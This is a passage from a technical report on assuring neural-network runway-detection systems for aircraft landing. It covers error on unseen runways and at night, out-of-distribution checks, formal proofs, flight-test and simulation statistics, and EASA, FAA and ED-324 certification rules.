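| Random real images | 0.4° | 1.6 pixels | 18 pixels | 78% |
| New approaches, Florida | 0.4° | 1.8 pixels | 13 pixels | 75% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 0.5° | 1.1 pixels | 32 pixels | 77% |
| New approaches, Brno | 0.9° | 5.8 pixels | 52 pixels | 42% |
| Runways absent from training | 1.7° | 17.3 pixels | 313 pixels | 22% |

On unseen runways, the typical error in the threshold distance was about eleven times as large as on random images. The typical angle error of 1.7 degrees would change the calculated height by about 3 metres in the earlier example of a 50-metre-wide runway 1 kilometre away. The network's stated uncertainty was also too small, since only 22% of these angle errors fell within one stated standard deviation. The Brno result is also a warning, because that runway was in the training set and only these approaches were new.

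The engineers attribute the problem to the network memorising features of its training runways, and they recommend more runways, a simpler network or more variation in the training images. Daedalean collected its images at only 14 airports. The study had no separate test set, so even these figures come from images engineers could consult while choosing a design.

### Night, fog and snow

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA study with GE Aerospace, shows how a change in lighting alone can affect a network's error. It compares five networks using the small TaxiNet images, which all come from one simulated runway. The table gives each network's squared error, which combines position in metres and heading in degrees.

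| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Networks trained only on daytime images had squared errors roughly 18 to 67 times larger at night. A network trained on all four conditions did much better at night, and even outperformed the one trained only on night images. But its squared error at night was still four to six times its daytime value, so its typical error was at least twice as large. This experiment cannot test performance at a new airport at night, which would combine two unfamiliar changes.

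The clearest result for fog is still the Airbus system's failure at Charlotte. LARD V2 contains only clear-daylight images, so scores on it do not apply to night, fog or snow. Bougacha and colleagues plan to use the flight simulators to vary cloud, light and season. Their X-Plane result suggests that engineers should check these simulated images against real ones before relying on them.

### Recognising an unfamiliar image

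A network keeps producing output outside its operating limits. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector to find runways only when the aircraft was within those limits, but it still found about 57% of runways when the aircraft was slightly outside them. So another part of the system has to determine when the output is usable.

Daedalean uses ordinary software to check the aircraft's rough position and the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness. A further check looks for *out-of-distribution inputs*, images unlike those for which the measured performance holds. It uses the combined uncertainty from the four copies of the runway extractor:

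score = ‖ *V*ᵢⱼ / (*σ̄*ᵢ *σ̄*ⱼ) ‖

Here *V* is the covariance matrix of the six measurements, and *σ̄*ᵢ is the typical standard deviation of measurement *i* on the training images. The double bars denote a norm, which reduces the matrix to a single number. If every stated standard deviation doubles, the score quadruples. The system rejects the image when the score exceeds a threshold.

To choose the threshold, the engineers collected false detections from flights, in which the system had cropped something that was not a runway. They compared the scores of these crops with those of ordinary runway images:

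| Threshold, relative to the 99th percentile of training scores | Runway images accepted (recall) | Accepted images that show a runway (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

The table above uses the only reading of recall that fits the study's numbers. The study's wording suggests that recall is the share of unfamiliar images caught, but that share falls as the threshold rises, while the reported recall increases.

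Precision depends on how many false detections were in the test, so it does not directly give the share of them that slip through. The chosen threshold let through about 1.4% of false detections if the test had as many of them as runway images, and about 7% if it had a fifth as many. The numbers in the last row put an upper limit of about 10% on this share. The engineers chose the threshold that maximises precision times recall, but a safety case should base it on the harm each kind of mistake can do.

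In every example of a mistake that the study gives, the check wrongly rejected a good image. These images show runways that are hard to see, very far away or very close. No example shows the check accepting a false detection, which is the more dangerous mistake. There are also no flight results for the check, because the engineers had switched it off for the Florida tests.

### What happens when the check fires

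Daedalean's system treats a rejected image as a missed detection, so it extrapolates briefly and then stops the guidance if rejections continue. Rejecting 3.6% of good images would remove about 19 of the 540 images in a 90-second approach, which is harmless if they are scattered. But many of the rejections happen because the runway is very distant or very close, so they will cluster at the start and end of the approach. Near the end, there is little time to switch to another source of guidance.

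Rejecting abnormal images is even less safe after touchdown. Paul and colleagues analyse a design with three cameras, each with its own network and its own filter for abnormal images. They grade the loss of data from all three as catastrophic, because the aircraft can no longer steer along the runway. If a snow shower made all three filters reject their images, it would cause this loss even though every filter had worked correctly.

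### Why known oddities are weak evidence about unknown ones

Daedalean's score depends on the network's own uncertainty, so it fails when the network is confidently wrong. For example, the network's measurements were biased on the unseen runways, even though those runways were inside the operating limits. They made up about a sixth of the held-out images. If the engineers tested the check on all the held-out images, it accepted more than three quarters of those showing unseen runways, even assuming that every wrongly rejected image was one of them. The engineers suggest scoring only the disagreement between the four copies. This would avoid rejecting images that are merely difficult, but it would still miss mistakes that the copies share.

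More generally, engineers can test a check only on the kinds of unfamiliar image they have collected. Suppose 90% of the unfamiliar images in service are false detections like those in the test, and the check catches 99% of them. The other 10% are kinds nobody collected, such as smoke or a half-repainted runway, and the check catches 20% of these. Overall it catches 91%, but about nine in ten of the images it misses are of the uncollected kinds. The test result would still be 99% if the check caught none of the uncollected kinds.

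Engineers can get better evidence by holding out whole kinds of unusual scene for testing, as they do with airports. They might choose the threshold using false detections, then test it on fog, glare and construction work that weren't used to set it. If the catch rate falls sharply from one kind to the next, they should expect the check to do at least as badly on an unknown kind. Recordings from ordinary flights can add unusual scenes that nobody selected, but only if someone reviews a random sample of the images the check accepted, since reviewing only the rejected ones would never reveal a miss.

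## What proofs, simulation and flight tests can show

Engineers can test a network only on the images they have. To make claims about other images, they can prove mathematically how the network behaves across a whole set of images, fly enough approaches to estimate a failure rate, or simulate approaches they cannot fly.

### Proving a property of a landing network

In *formal verification*, the kind of proof researchers attempted for TaxiNet, engineers first state a property, such as a limit on the pitch command within a block of positions. A program then bounds the network's output over every image the camera could take from that block, and combines the bounds with the aircraft's equations of motion.

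The program computes bounds one layer at a time. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, 2*a* − 3*b*), where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output must lie between 0.2 and 0.9, and the next layer takes that range as its input. These bounds contain every possible output, but they are often too wide because the arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. If two neurons both output *a*, their difference is always zero, but their separate ranges allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The program may therefore fail to prove some true properties, but any property it does prove is true.

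In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) carried out all three steps for a small landing controller. The network has two layers of 128 neurons, takes 16-by-16 images whose pixels are either black or white, and commands a pitch rate. They rewrote the geometry of an ideal camera as a second neural network with hand-set weights, which lights up each pixel that a runway edge crosses. They then joined the two networks into a single calculation from aircraft position to command, as Katz and colleagues had done for TaxiNet with a learned image generator. They divided the possible views into 4,096 blocks. Checking one block took 76 seconds on average, so checking them all would take about three and a half days.

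The network satisfied the property, but the property is far weaker than a safe landing. It requires only that the aircraft avoid one state, 800 metres along the runway axis and 200 metres up, with a pitch of 57 degrees. Within each block, the command may differ from its value at the centre by up to 63 degrees a second. The analysis covers 20 steps, or two seconds of flight, in which the aircraft always heads straight for the runway at a constant 25 metres a second.

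Larger images are a further obstacle because the camera model needs 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge. That is about 17,000 neurons per edge for these images and 1.1 million for the 128-by-128 crop in Daedalean's system. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge this problem and that their model has no image noise.

### Certifying the position estimate

A proof can also cover the estimated position and leave the steering to conventional software. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) presents a filter that checks an unverified network's estimate. The method divides the possible aircraft positions and pitch angles into small cells and calculates which pixels the runway's edges could light up from each cell. The filter removes all other pixels and tests whether the remaining lines could be a runway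 seen from that cell. The cells that pass form a region that must contain the aircraft. If the network's estimate falls outside this region, the filter replaces it with the region's centre.

This bounds the error whatever the network does, provided nothing else in the picture touches the runway's edges or looks like a runway. The bridged river and the parallel runway on the Florida flights broke that condition. The model also leaves out yaw and roll, so the proof does not apply to an aircraft pointing into a crosswind.

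*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) covers all six pose numbers and uses 200-by-200-pixel images. In a simulated landing with targets on the runway, the certified region contained the true pose in all 100 sampled cases. The region was small near the target and larger farther away, where different poses produce nearly the same image.

Bruvik and colleagues point out that certified bounds of this kind, including those from Luo and colleagues' work on learned pose estimation, are not protection levels. Calculating them does not involve listing the possible faults, dividing an allowed risk among them or comparing the result with an alert limit. An engineer would have to add these steps to use such a bound in a safety case.

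### The images a proof leaves out

Like the TaxiNet proof, these proofs cover only images that their model can produce. The images in the 2022 proof show two clean lines on an empty background, without rubber deposits, shadows, glare or trees. If one real approach in 10,000 presents a scene outside the model, the proof does not cover that approach, and that rate is a thousand times higher than a target of one in 10 million. Engineers can find out how often such scenes occur only by observing real approaches.

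The model of the aircraft's motion can be wrong too. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) used a verification tool to calculate everywhere a small aircraft that lands vertically on a pad could go, including when a camera located the pad. The researchers found simulated runs in which the aircraft behaved unlike the real vehicle, removed them by hand, and then verified that it would land on the pad without hitting obstacles. That is reasonable if they judged every run correctly, but someone could remove a real fault this way by mistaking it for a simulator fault.

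Valentin and colleagues similarly describe formal methods as needing strong assumptions and scaling poorly to complex problems. Paul and colleagues add that the safety argument has to connect a network's accuracy and training data to hazards for the whole aircraft, so analysing the network in isolation is not enough. Proofs are most useful for the conventional parts of the system, such as the pose calculation and the steering rule, where engineers can specify the inputs completely.

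### How many approaches a claim needs

If a system fails on a fraction *p* of approaches, the probability of *n* independent approaches without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Eighteen approaches without a failure would therefore show only that the rate is below about 15%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

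The table applies this to the limits calculated earlier. The last column assumes one test aircraft that flies 20 approaches every day.

| Claim about dangerous camera errors | Limit | Approaches needed, with no failure | Time for one aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft, autonomous, with a good monitor | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 10 months |
| Light aircraft, advising a pilot | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 8 years |
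| Airliner, autonomous, with a good monitor | 1 in 2 million | 6 million | 820 years |
| Any system with this limit | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 4,100 years |

A single failure raises the number of approaches needed from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. Flight testing alone could support the first claim and perhaps, with several aircraft, the second. The airliner claims need other evidence, and the claim in the third row already depends on a monitor that catches 999 errors in 1,000.

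### Why thousands of images are not thousands of trials

Eighteen approaches of 90 seconds, at six images a second, produce about 9,700 images. If each were an independent trial and none showed a failure, the bound would be about one in 3,200 images. But errors within one approach are correlated, as Daedalean's measurements showed. If *ρ* is the correlation between errors in two images from the same approach, and each approach has *m* images, then *n* images are worth only this many independent ones:

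*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 540 images per approach and a correlation of 0.1 between errors within an approach, the 9,700 images are equivalent to about 180 independent images. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 36. An error that lasts for the whole approach has a correlation of 1, so the images are equivalent to 18 independent ones, one for each approach.

Treating a network's misses in successive images as independent can make a system look thousands of times safer than it is. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how often the tracking software would lose the runway during five minutes if the network missed it in 10% of images. If the software gives up after five misses in a row, the probability is 1.6%. If it gives up only after ten, the probability falls to about 1.6 in 10 million. The calculation assumes independence, which they describe as a simplification. If glare hides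 the runway for ten consecutive images on one approach in a thousand, the real probability is at least 6,000 times higher.

### What happened on the 2021 test flights

Daedalean demonstrated its prototype on 31 March 2021 in a Cessna 182 on Florida's Atlantic coast, with two FAA observers aboard. The first flight left shortly after midday in clear weather with a few clouds. The second left at 18:06, encountered severe glare and continued until after sunset. Descent angles ranged from three to eight degrees. The two flights used five runways at three airports, and only the two runways at Vero Beach were new to the network.

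The number of approaches is slightly unclear. Balduzzi and colleagues count eighteen in their summary. In the main text they describe eight on the first flight and ten on the second, plus a final landing after each, which makes twenty. They also plot twenty in the appendix, but assign eleven to the first flight and nine to the second. The appendix captions place all nine at Vero Beach, while the main text places only three of the second flight's approaches there.

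By either count, these were not twenty clean approaches. The appendix describes these outcomes:

| Outcome in the appendix | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Lost track of the runway for a time | 3 |
| Never locked on to the intended runway and gave no guidance | 1 |
| Wrong height and distance, from a wrong runway size in the database | 2 |
| Tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance | 2 |
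| No failure noted | 12 |

According to the main text, the system also failed to find the runway on the last landing, in light well below its operating limit. The FAA pilots reported that in the evening it did not detect a runway they could see.

The two approaches with wrong guidance are the most serious, and the records conflict about them. The appendix lists them as approaches six and eight of the second flight. The main text describes approaches six and eight of the first flight, on which the system failed to lock on to the intended runway but correctly gave no guidance. These may be four separate approaches, or two recorded inconsistently. If there were only two, it is unclear whether the system withheld guidance or gave wrong guidance without a warning. A safety case would need the original flight data to settle this.

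Two failures in twenty approaches are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%. This figure doesn't predict the failure rate of a finished product, because the pilots deliberately made sharp turns and the prototype's check for unfamiliar images was switched off. The engineers report that a later version recognises the situation in these two approaches and gives no guidance. That result is useful, but it comes from testing a failure they already knew about.

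### A guarantee that assumes a million images

Balduzzi and colleagues also calculated *generalisation guarantees*, which limit how far a network's performance on new images can differ from its performance on test images. They divided each error by the network's stated standard deviation and bounded the average of the result:

|*μ* − *μ̂*| ≤ √2 · *σ* · erf⁻¹(1 − *δ*) / √*n*

Here *μ̂* is the average in the test set, *μ* is the true average, *σ* is the true spread and *n* is the number of test images. The inverse error function erf⁻¹ comes from the bell curve, and *δ* is the probability that a test set breaks the bound by chance. A similar but longer formula bounds the spread.

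For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, the measured average was 0.28 and the spread 0.57, both in units of the stated standard deviation. The guarantee puts the true average between 0.255 and 0.313 and the true spread between 0.37 and 0.74. The chance that a misleading test set has made any of the guarantees false is one in 10 million. That figure does not limit how often dangerous errors occur, although it resembles an aviation safety target.

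The result depends on several assumptions:

- The test set has a million independent images. The engineers had no such set and say openly that they assumed it for the example.
- The averages and spreads from the smaller validation set would be the same in the larger one. The validation set also leaves out a runway with biased errors.
- The errors follow a bell curve. The study's own plots depart from one mainly at the extremes, which are the errors that matter most for safety.

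Daedalean kept roughly 30,000 real images out of training, if the 15% it held back applied equally to real and synthetic images. If those images were all independent, the margin on the average would grow from 0.03 to 0.17 standard deviations. But they come from only about 55 approaches, and if each approach counts as one independent sample, the margin is almost four standard deviations, which makes the guarantee useless.

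Collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and 20 people could label them in about six weeks. That is feasible, but the flying would cover only about 1,850 approaches. If none had a dangerous error, that would show that such errors occur in fewer than about one in 600 approaches.

Even exact knowledge of the average error and its spread would put only a weak limit on how often large errors occur. Under Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the probability of an error more than *k* standard deviations from the average can be as high as 1/*k*². To guarantee no more than one such error in two million, *k* would have to be about 1,400, whereas about five is enough if the errors follow a bell curve. Any step from these guarantees to a hazard target therefore depends almost entirely on the bell-curve assumption.

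Other guarantees are based on the network's size and structure and need no extra test data, but they are much weaker. In one example the engineers cite, this approach guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for an image classifier whose measured accuracy was 65%.

### How simulation supports conventional autoland

Conventional autoland has the same counting problem, because about 100 test landings cannot by themselves verify limits of one in a million. Its developers use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer simulates a very large number of landings, choosing the wind, aircraft weight, radio-beam errors and other conditions at random for each. They then compare the simulated touchdowns with those of the test landings.

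The test landings alone could not establish the rate. A hundred landings determine the standard deviation of the touchdown position only to within about 14%. If that standard deviation is 3.4 metres instead of 3, the probability of landing more than 15 metres off the centreline rises from about 6 in 10 million to about 100 in 10 million. The simulator covers the rare combinations of conditions, and the test landings show whether it predicts ordinary landings correctly.

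Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to within about 10% takes roughly 100 million simulated landings, enough to produce about 100 failures. If the system uses a camera, those landings require 54 billion images. The fastest networks processed 60 images a second on a laptop, so a thousand such computers would need about ten days to process them all, plus the time to render them. Computing power is therefore a smaller obstacle than the lack of an agreed error model for cameras.

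One shortcut is to leave out the images and simulate only the network's errors, as Balduzzi and colleagues did in their filter comparison. They point out that a full analysis could then simulate a very large number of approaches with very little computation. The results for rare errors would still depend on the assumed error distribution.

### What would validate a simulated camera image

A simulated image must cause the same errors in the network as the real scene, but it doesn't have to look real to a person. Engineers can test this by flying an approach while recording an accurate reference position, then simulating the same approach with the same sun, weather and aircraft motion. They run the network on both sets of images and compare the average error, its spread and how long errors last.

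The comparison matters because, in one of its measurements, Daedalean's network typically made errors twice as large on real images as on synthetic ones. If a dangerous error is five standard deviations away in a simulation that uses the smaller error, it would be only 2.5 away with real images, and its probability would rise from about 6 in 10 million to about one in 80.

A simulator that matches real flights on ordinary approaches may not match them on failures, so engineers should also compare failures directly. They can recreate each failure from a real flight in the simulator and see whether the network fails there too. They can also fly with a safety pilot in conditions where the simulator predicts a failure. Both comparisons validate the simulator only for the kinds of conditions flown, so checks made in clear daylight don't validate it for wet runways at night.

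### Searching for failures

Most landings in random simulation are easy. A targeted search scores how close each simulated approach came to danger, then changes the sun, haze or flight path to make the next one more dangerous. Valentin and colleagues note that such methods need no knowledge of the system's internal workings and handle complex systems better than formal proofs do. These methods were an important part of the safety case for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The closest published example for landing vision is still the simulator testing of TaxiNet, which revealed that TaxiNet had trouble with the aircraft's own shadow.

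A search finds failures but does not show how often they occur. *Importance sampling* can estimate that as well. It simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives each result a weight to correct for this:

weight = real probability of the conditions / probability used in the simulation

Suppose severe glare occurs on one approach in 1,000 and the system fails on one in 1,000 of those, for an overall rate of one in a million. An engineer runs 200,000 simulated approaches, half of them with glare. The glare runs produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500. The weighted total is 0.2 failures in 200,000 runs, which gives the correct rate of one in a million. Plain simulation would need about 100 million runs for the same precision.

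The estimate is precise only for glare. If the 100,000 runs without glare contain no failures, they show only that the failure rate in other conditions is below about one in 33,000. A failure in snow could be ten times as common as the glare failure and still not appear. The weights also depend on the engineer's assumption about how often glare occurs, so if glare is twice as common as assumed, the true failure rate is twice the estimate.

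### Recording without steering

Once a camera is installed, the vision system can run on ordinary flights without the pilots or autopilot using its output. The computer records the guidance it would have given, and engineers compare this with the aircraft's actual position. A fleet of 300 airliners, each landing four times a day, would record 60,000 approaches in 50 days and 6 million in about 14 years. The recordings also capture conditions that nobody thought to simulate. The Airbus network, for example, failed on images of fog at Charlotte that came from real approaches.

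The comparison needs a reference much more accurate than the error being measured. Ordinary GPS is not accurate enough to reveal a 6.5-metre camera error reliably. The best references are at large airports, but the case for a camera is strongest at small ones, so test aircraft with their own precise positioning would have to cover those. They would record approaches much more slowly. A silent trial also can't show how the aircraft responds to the camera's errors. Testing that requires simulation and supervised flights.

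When recordings reveal a failure, the company will probably retrain the network, and the record of approaches without a failure will then apply only to the old version. If the company has kept the images, it can test the new network on them, because the camera never influenced the flight path. Images used for retraining are no longer an independent test, so the company should set aside all recordings from some airports and some periods before anyone looks for failures in them.

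## Certification rules for learned functions in aircraft

Proofs, simulations and recorded landing approaches count toward approval only if the regulator accepts them as evidence. For ordinary aircraft software, regulators and manufacturers agreed long ago on what evidence is needed. Trained networks don't fit that scheme, and as of late 2026 the rules that would extend it to them are still drafts.

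### What DO-178C can and cannot check

The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C (published in Europe as ED-12C), a standard from the US body RTCA, as the way to show that airborne software is sound. Engineers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, break them down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and write the code. They record the links in both directions, so that every requirement has code and all code has a requirement. They then test the code against each requirement and measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code the tests ran. If no test reached a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code serves no stated purpose.

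The development assurance level determines how much of this a company must do. DO-178C has 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. At level D, the company tests only against the high-level requirements. From level C upwards, it must also verify the low-level requirements and show that its tests ran every statement in the code.

A network can satisfy much of the certification rules while giving wrong answers. The program that runs it is mostly loops that multiply and add, which engineers can trace to a requirement such as "multiply the inputs by the stored weights". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. The same test case would also reach 100% coverage on a network with random weights.

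DO-178C requires the company to show that data files are correct and complete. An engineer can do that for a table of flap speeds because a requirement states each value, but no requirement states the correct value for any of the millions of weights in a runway network. The standard is still useful for the pose calculation, the database software and a conventional monitor. It does not settle whether the weights are right, and the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning concludes that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

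### The W-shaped process, step by step

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA and Daedalean later credited their March 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, with identifying a W-shaped version for machine learning. The extra V covers data and training. EASA called the report a first major step in defining learning assurance, the planned activities that justify confidence in a learned function. According to EASA (2021), a second report, which followed ten months of further work, covered running the trained network on aircraft hardware, the role of explanations, and how to include networks in a system safety assessment.

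For a runway camera, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. *Requirements.* Engineers turn the hazard assessment into requirements for the network. The resulting document states the operating limits, the largest tolerable error and how often the network may exceed it.
2. *Data management.* They collect, label and divide the images. This produces the training, validation and test sets, a record of where each image came from, and measurements of label error and coverage.
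3. *Learning process management.* Before training, they choose the type of network, the training formula and the scores it must reach, and write these down in a plan.
4. *Training.* This produces the frozen weights, a log of the training runs and the errors on the validation set.
5. *Learning verification.* They run the finished network on test images that nobody used during development. The results are its error, its calibration and a limit on how much worse it may be on new images.
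6. *Implementation.* They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and document every conversion.
7. *Verification of the converted network.* They run both versions on the same images and report the differences.
8. *Independent verification of data and learning.* Other engineers check that the datasets met their requirements and that the team followed its plan. They produce a verification report.
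9. *Requirements verification.* The company tests the installed system against the requirements from the first step, and the test results complete the evidence.

The conversion can cause larger errors than expected. Suppose the engineers round each coordinate in Daedalean's 128-pixel crop to one of 256 values to suit a small processor. The values are then half a pixel apart in the crop, or about four pixels in the camera image of the earlier example. Rounding alone could move a runway edge by up to two camera pixels, or about 0.3 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre.

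Step 5 is the weakest. In its guidance, EASA asks for quantifiable limits on the difference between test performance and performance on new images. In the best-documented example for a landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues had to assume a million independent test images to get a useful limit. A company could therefore complete all nine steps and still not have the failure rate its hazard assessment requires.

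The same study maps the W-shape onto DO-178C and adds a *Plan for Learning Aspects of Certification*, by analogy with the plan that DO-178C already requires for software. The existing evidence and the additions divide roughly like this:

| Evidence | Stays the same | Added for a learned function |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan for the software | Plan for data, training and verification |
| Requirements | What the software must do | Operating limits, data quality, permitted error |
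| Design | Code traced to requirements | Datasets, network type and training settings |
| Tests | A test of every requirement, with code coverage | Error, calibration and robustness on unused images |
| Final program | Correct operation on the aircraft's computer | Comparison with the network as trained |
| Version control | Code and programming tools | Images, labels, weights and training runs |

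### Europe's proposals

EASA is writing general rules first. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, under rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it would also allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

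The public comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments, so it is not yet clear what EASA will change.

Even a final version would not specify how a company should certify a landing camera. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA planned that proposal for 2026, but it had not appeared by September. Until the rules exist, EASA handles applications individually, with special conditions based on its concept papers, which give guidance on what it expects to see.

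The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, limits a landing system most. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will initially accept only applications with no learned parts at level A or B, and only networks trained offline on labelled examples. Under the grades in the Daedalean study, guidance that advises a pilot in clear daylight would qualify because it needs level C, but guidance for an autonomous aircraft would be excluded because it needs level A.

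EASA (2026) published the third issue of its concept paper as a proposal in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no person present. It gives developers of autonomous landing something to respond to, but it is still two steps away from a binding rule. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists its guidance, proposals and research but names no approved product.

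### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains principles but no detailed certification requirements. It distinguishes a *learned* system, whose weights are frozen, from a *learning* one that keeps changing in service, and limits the first approvals to learned systems. It recommends starting with functions of low criticality and using existing processes wherever they work. Where they don't, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method for the particular project in an *issue paper*.

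The most useful precedent is a network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network's design, operating limits, training data and test results to the FAA, which approved an issue paper on how to show compliance. Collins chose this function because it is only level D. The network also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so in principle engineers can calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output.

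A runway camera has neither advantage. It needs at least level C, where the tracing requirements are much stricter, and no algorithm can supply the right corner positions for an arbitrary photograph. Bougacha and colleagues report that the coming joint standard will include ACAS-Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, as an example. This test case has the same limitation, because its networks imitate a table of known answers. The researchers in the French programme behind the LARD images moved on to runway detection because they wanted a harder case.

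*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify learned functions with confidence.

### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, have been working together on machine learning since 2019. Their standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If both regulators recognise it, a company could follow one process and submit the result to both, as it does with DO-178C.

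The planned publication date of ED-324 has been pushed back at least twice. An older copy of the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a target of 31 December 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August 2025 presentation to the FAA, gives June 2026 and reports about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026.

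According to the 2025 presentation, the first issue will cover only networks that learn offline from labelled examples and don't change in service, and only up to level C. It will leave out information security and human factors. A later issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

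The FAA also has a more basic objection, which is that the draft concentrates on how a company develops a network and too little on the finished product. It wants requirements and evidence for six properties of the trained model:

- precision, or how closely its output matches the expected output in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the operating limits
- expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its output
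- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across all valid inputs

Emphasizing measurements seems right for a landing camera. A carefully documented process produced the network that gave biased guidance at an unfamiliar runway, but measurements revealed the bias. However, measurements can't reveal the rarest failures.

### Is a measured error rate enough when failure is catastrophic?

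Some developers argue that careful development and a measured error rate should be enough at any assurance level. Luuk van Dijk, a co-founder of Daedalean, told Aviation Today (2020) that nothing in the software process guarantees a system will fail no more than once in ten million flight hours. Regulators accept conventional level A software without a measured failure rate, so on this view it would be inconsistent to reject a network that has been through an equally strict process and also has a measured error rate. Van Dijk adds the condition that the training and test data must represent the randomness of the real world. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an industry specialist named Ford similarly wants to judge each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it uses a neural network.

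Nobody has measured a failure rate of one in a billion for conventional flight-control software either. But reviewers can find and remove mistakes by reading the program, and decades of service suggest that this works. A network has errors that reviewers cannot find by reading, and its developers know from their own tests that some remain. The safety argument for a network therefore has to rely more on its measured error rate.

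The opposing view is that the system's architecture must prevent a network error from causing a catastrophe by itself. The bars on levels A and B reflect this caution. EASA cites limited operating experience and the lack of accepted assurance methods, and the ED-324 committee describes its limit as a guard against "novelty uncertainties". ARP4754B, the guideline for aircraft systems, permits one such design. If a catastrophe can occur only when two independent parts both fail, one part can be at level A and the other at level C. A conventional monitor could be at level A and the camera network at level C.

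EASA does not grant a network a lower assurance level merely because it sits inside a larger system, so the company has to prove that the monitor is independent. A residual check on the runway corners the network predicts would not be enough, because it would also pass if the network consistently located the corners of the wrong runway.

The earlier budget roughly shows how much the architecture helps. The table compares the rate each system needs with one in 600, the rate that a million test images without a dangerous error could demonstrate.

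| System | Dangerous camera errors allowed | Improvement needed beyond the measured 1 in 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, no monitor | 1 in 2 billion landings | about 3 million times |
| Airliner, good independent monitor | 1 in 2 million | about 3,000 times |
| Light single-engine aircraft, no monitor | 1 in 2 million | about 3,000 times |
| Light single-engine aircraft, good independent monitor | 1 in 2,000 | about 3 times |

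Process evidence would have to fill the gap in the last column, and nobody knows how to calculate how much of it such evidence fills. More flying could close a gap of a factor of three. Good documentation cannot plausibly close a gap of a factor of three million, so the case for architecture is much stronger for airliners, although a factor of 3,000 remains even then.

Relying on architecture also has a practical drawback, because a monitor needs its own information about where the runway is. At the runways where a camera is most useful, there may be no other source good enough to check the camera against.

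The level C limit is less restrictive for small aircraft. Under the FAA's guidance, a function whose failure would be catastrophic needs only level C in an aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds, so the first issue of ED-324 could in principle cover a network that lands such an aircraft autonomously. The Daedalean study used level A for the autonomous case, and nobody has yet tested whether a regulator would accept a lower level.

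### What to show again after a change

When engineers change conventional software, they trace which requirements and code the change affects and repeat the tests for those parts. Retraining a network can alter every weight slightly, so engineers cannot assume that any of its behaviour is unchanged. In the TaxiNet experiments, extra training on one runway crossing lowered the network's overall pass rate. EASA also requires an impact analysis when the computer or the development tools change, and earlier approval does not automatically apply to the changed system.

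For a landing camera, the division would be roughly this:

| Change | Evidence that can remain | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Hazard assessment, operating limits, pose calculation | Errors in every condition, calibration, how long errors last, thresholds for rejecting images, comparison of trained and converted network |
| New lens or sensor | Hazard assessment, runway database | Camera calibration, brightness and sharpness limits, all network results on images from the new camera |
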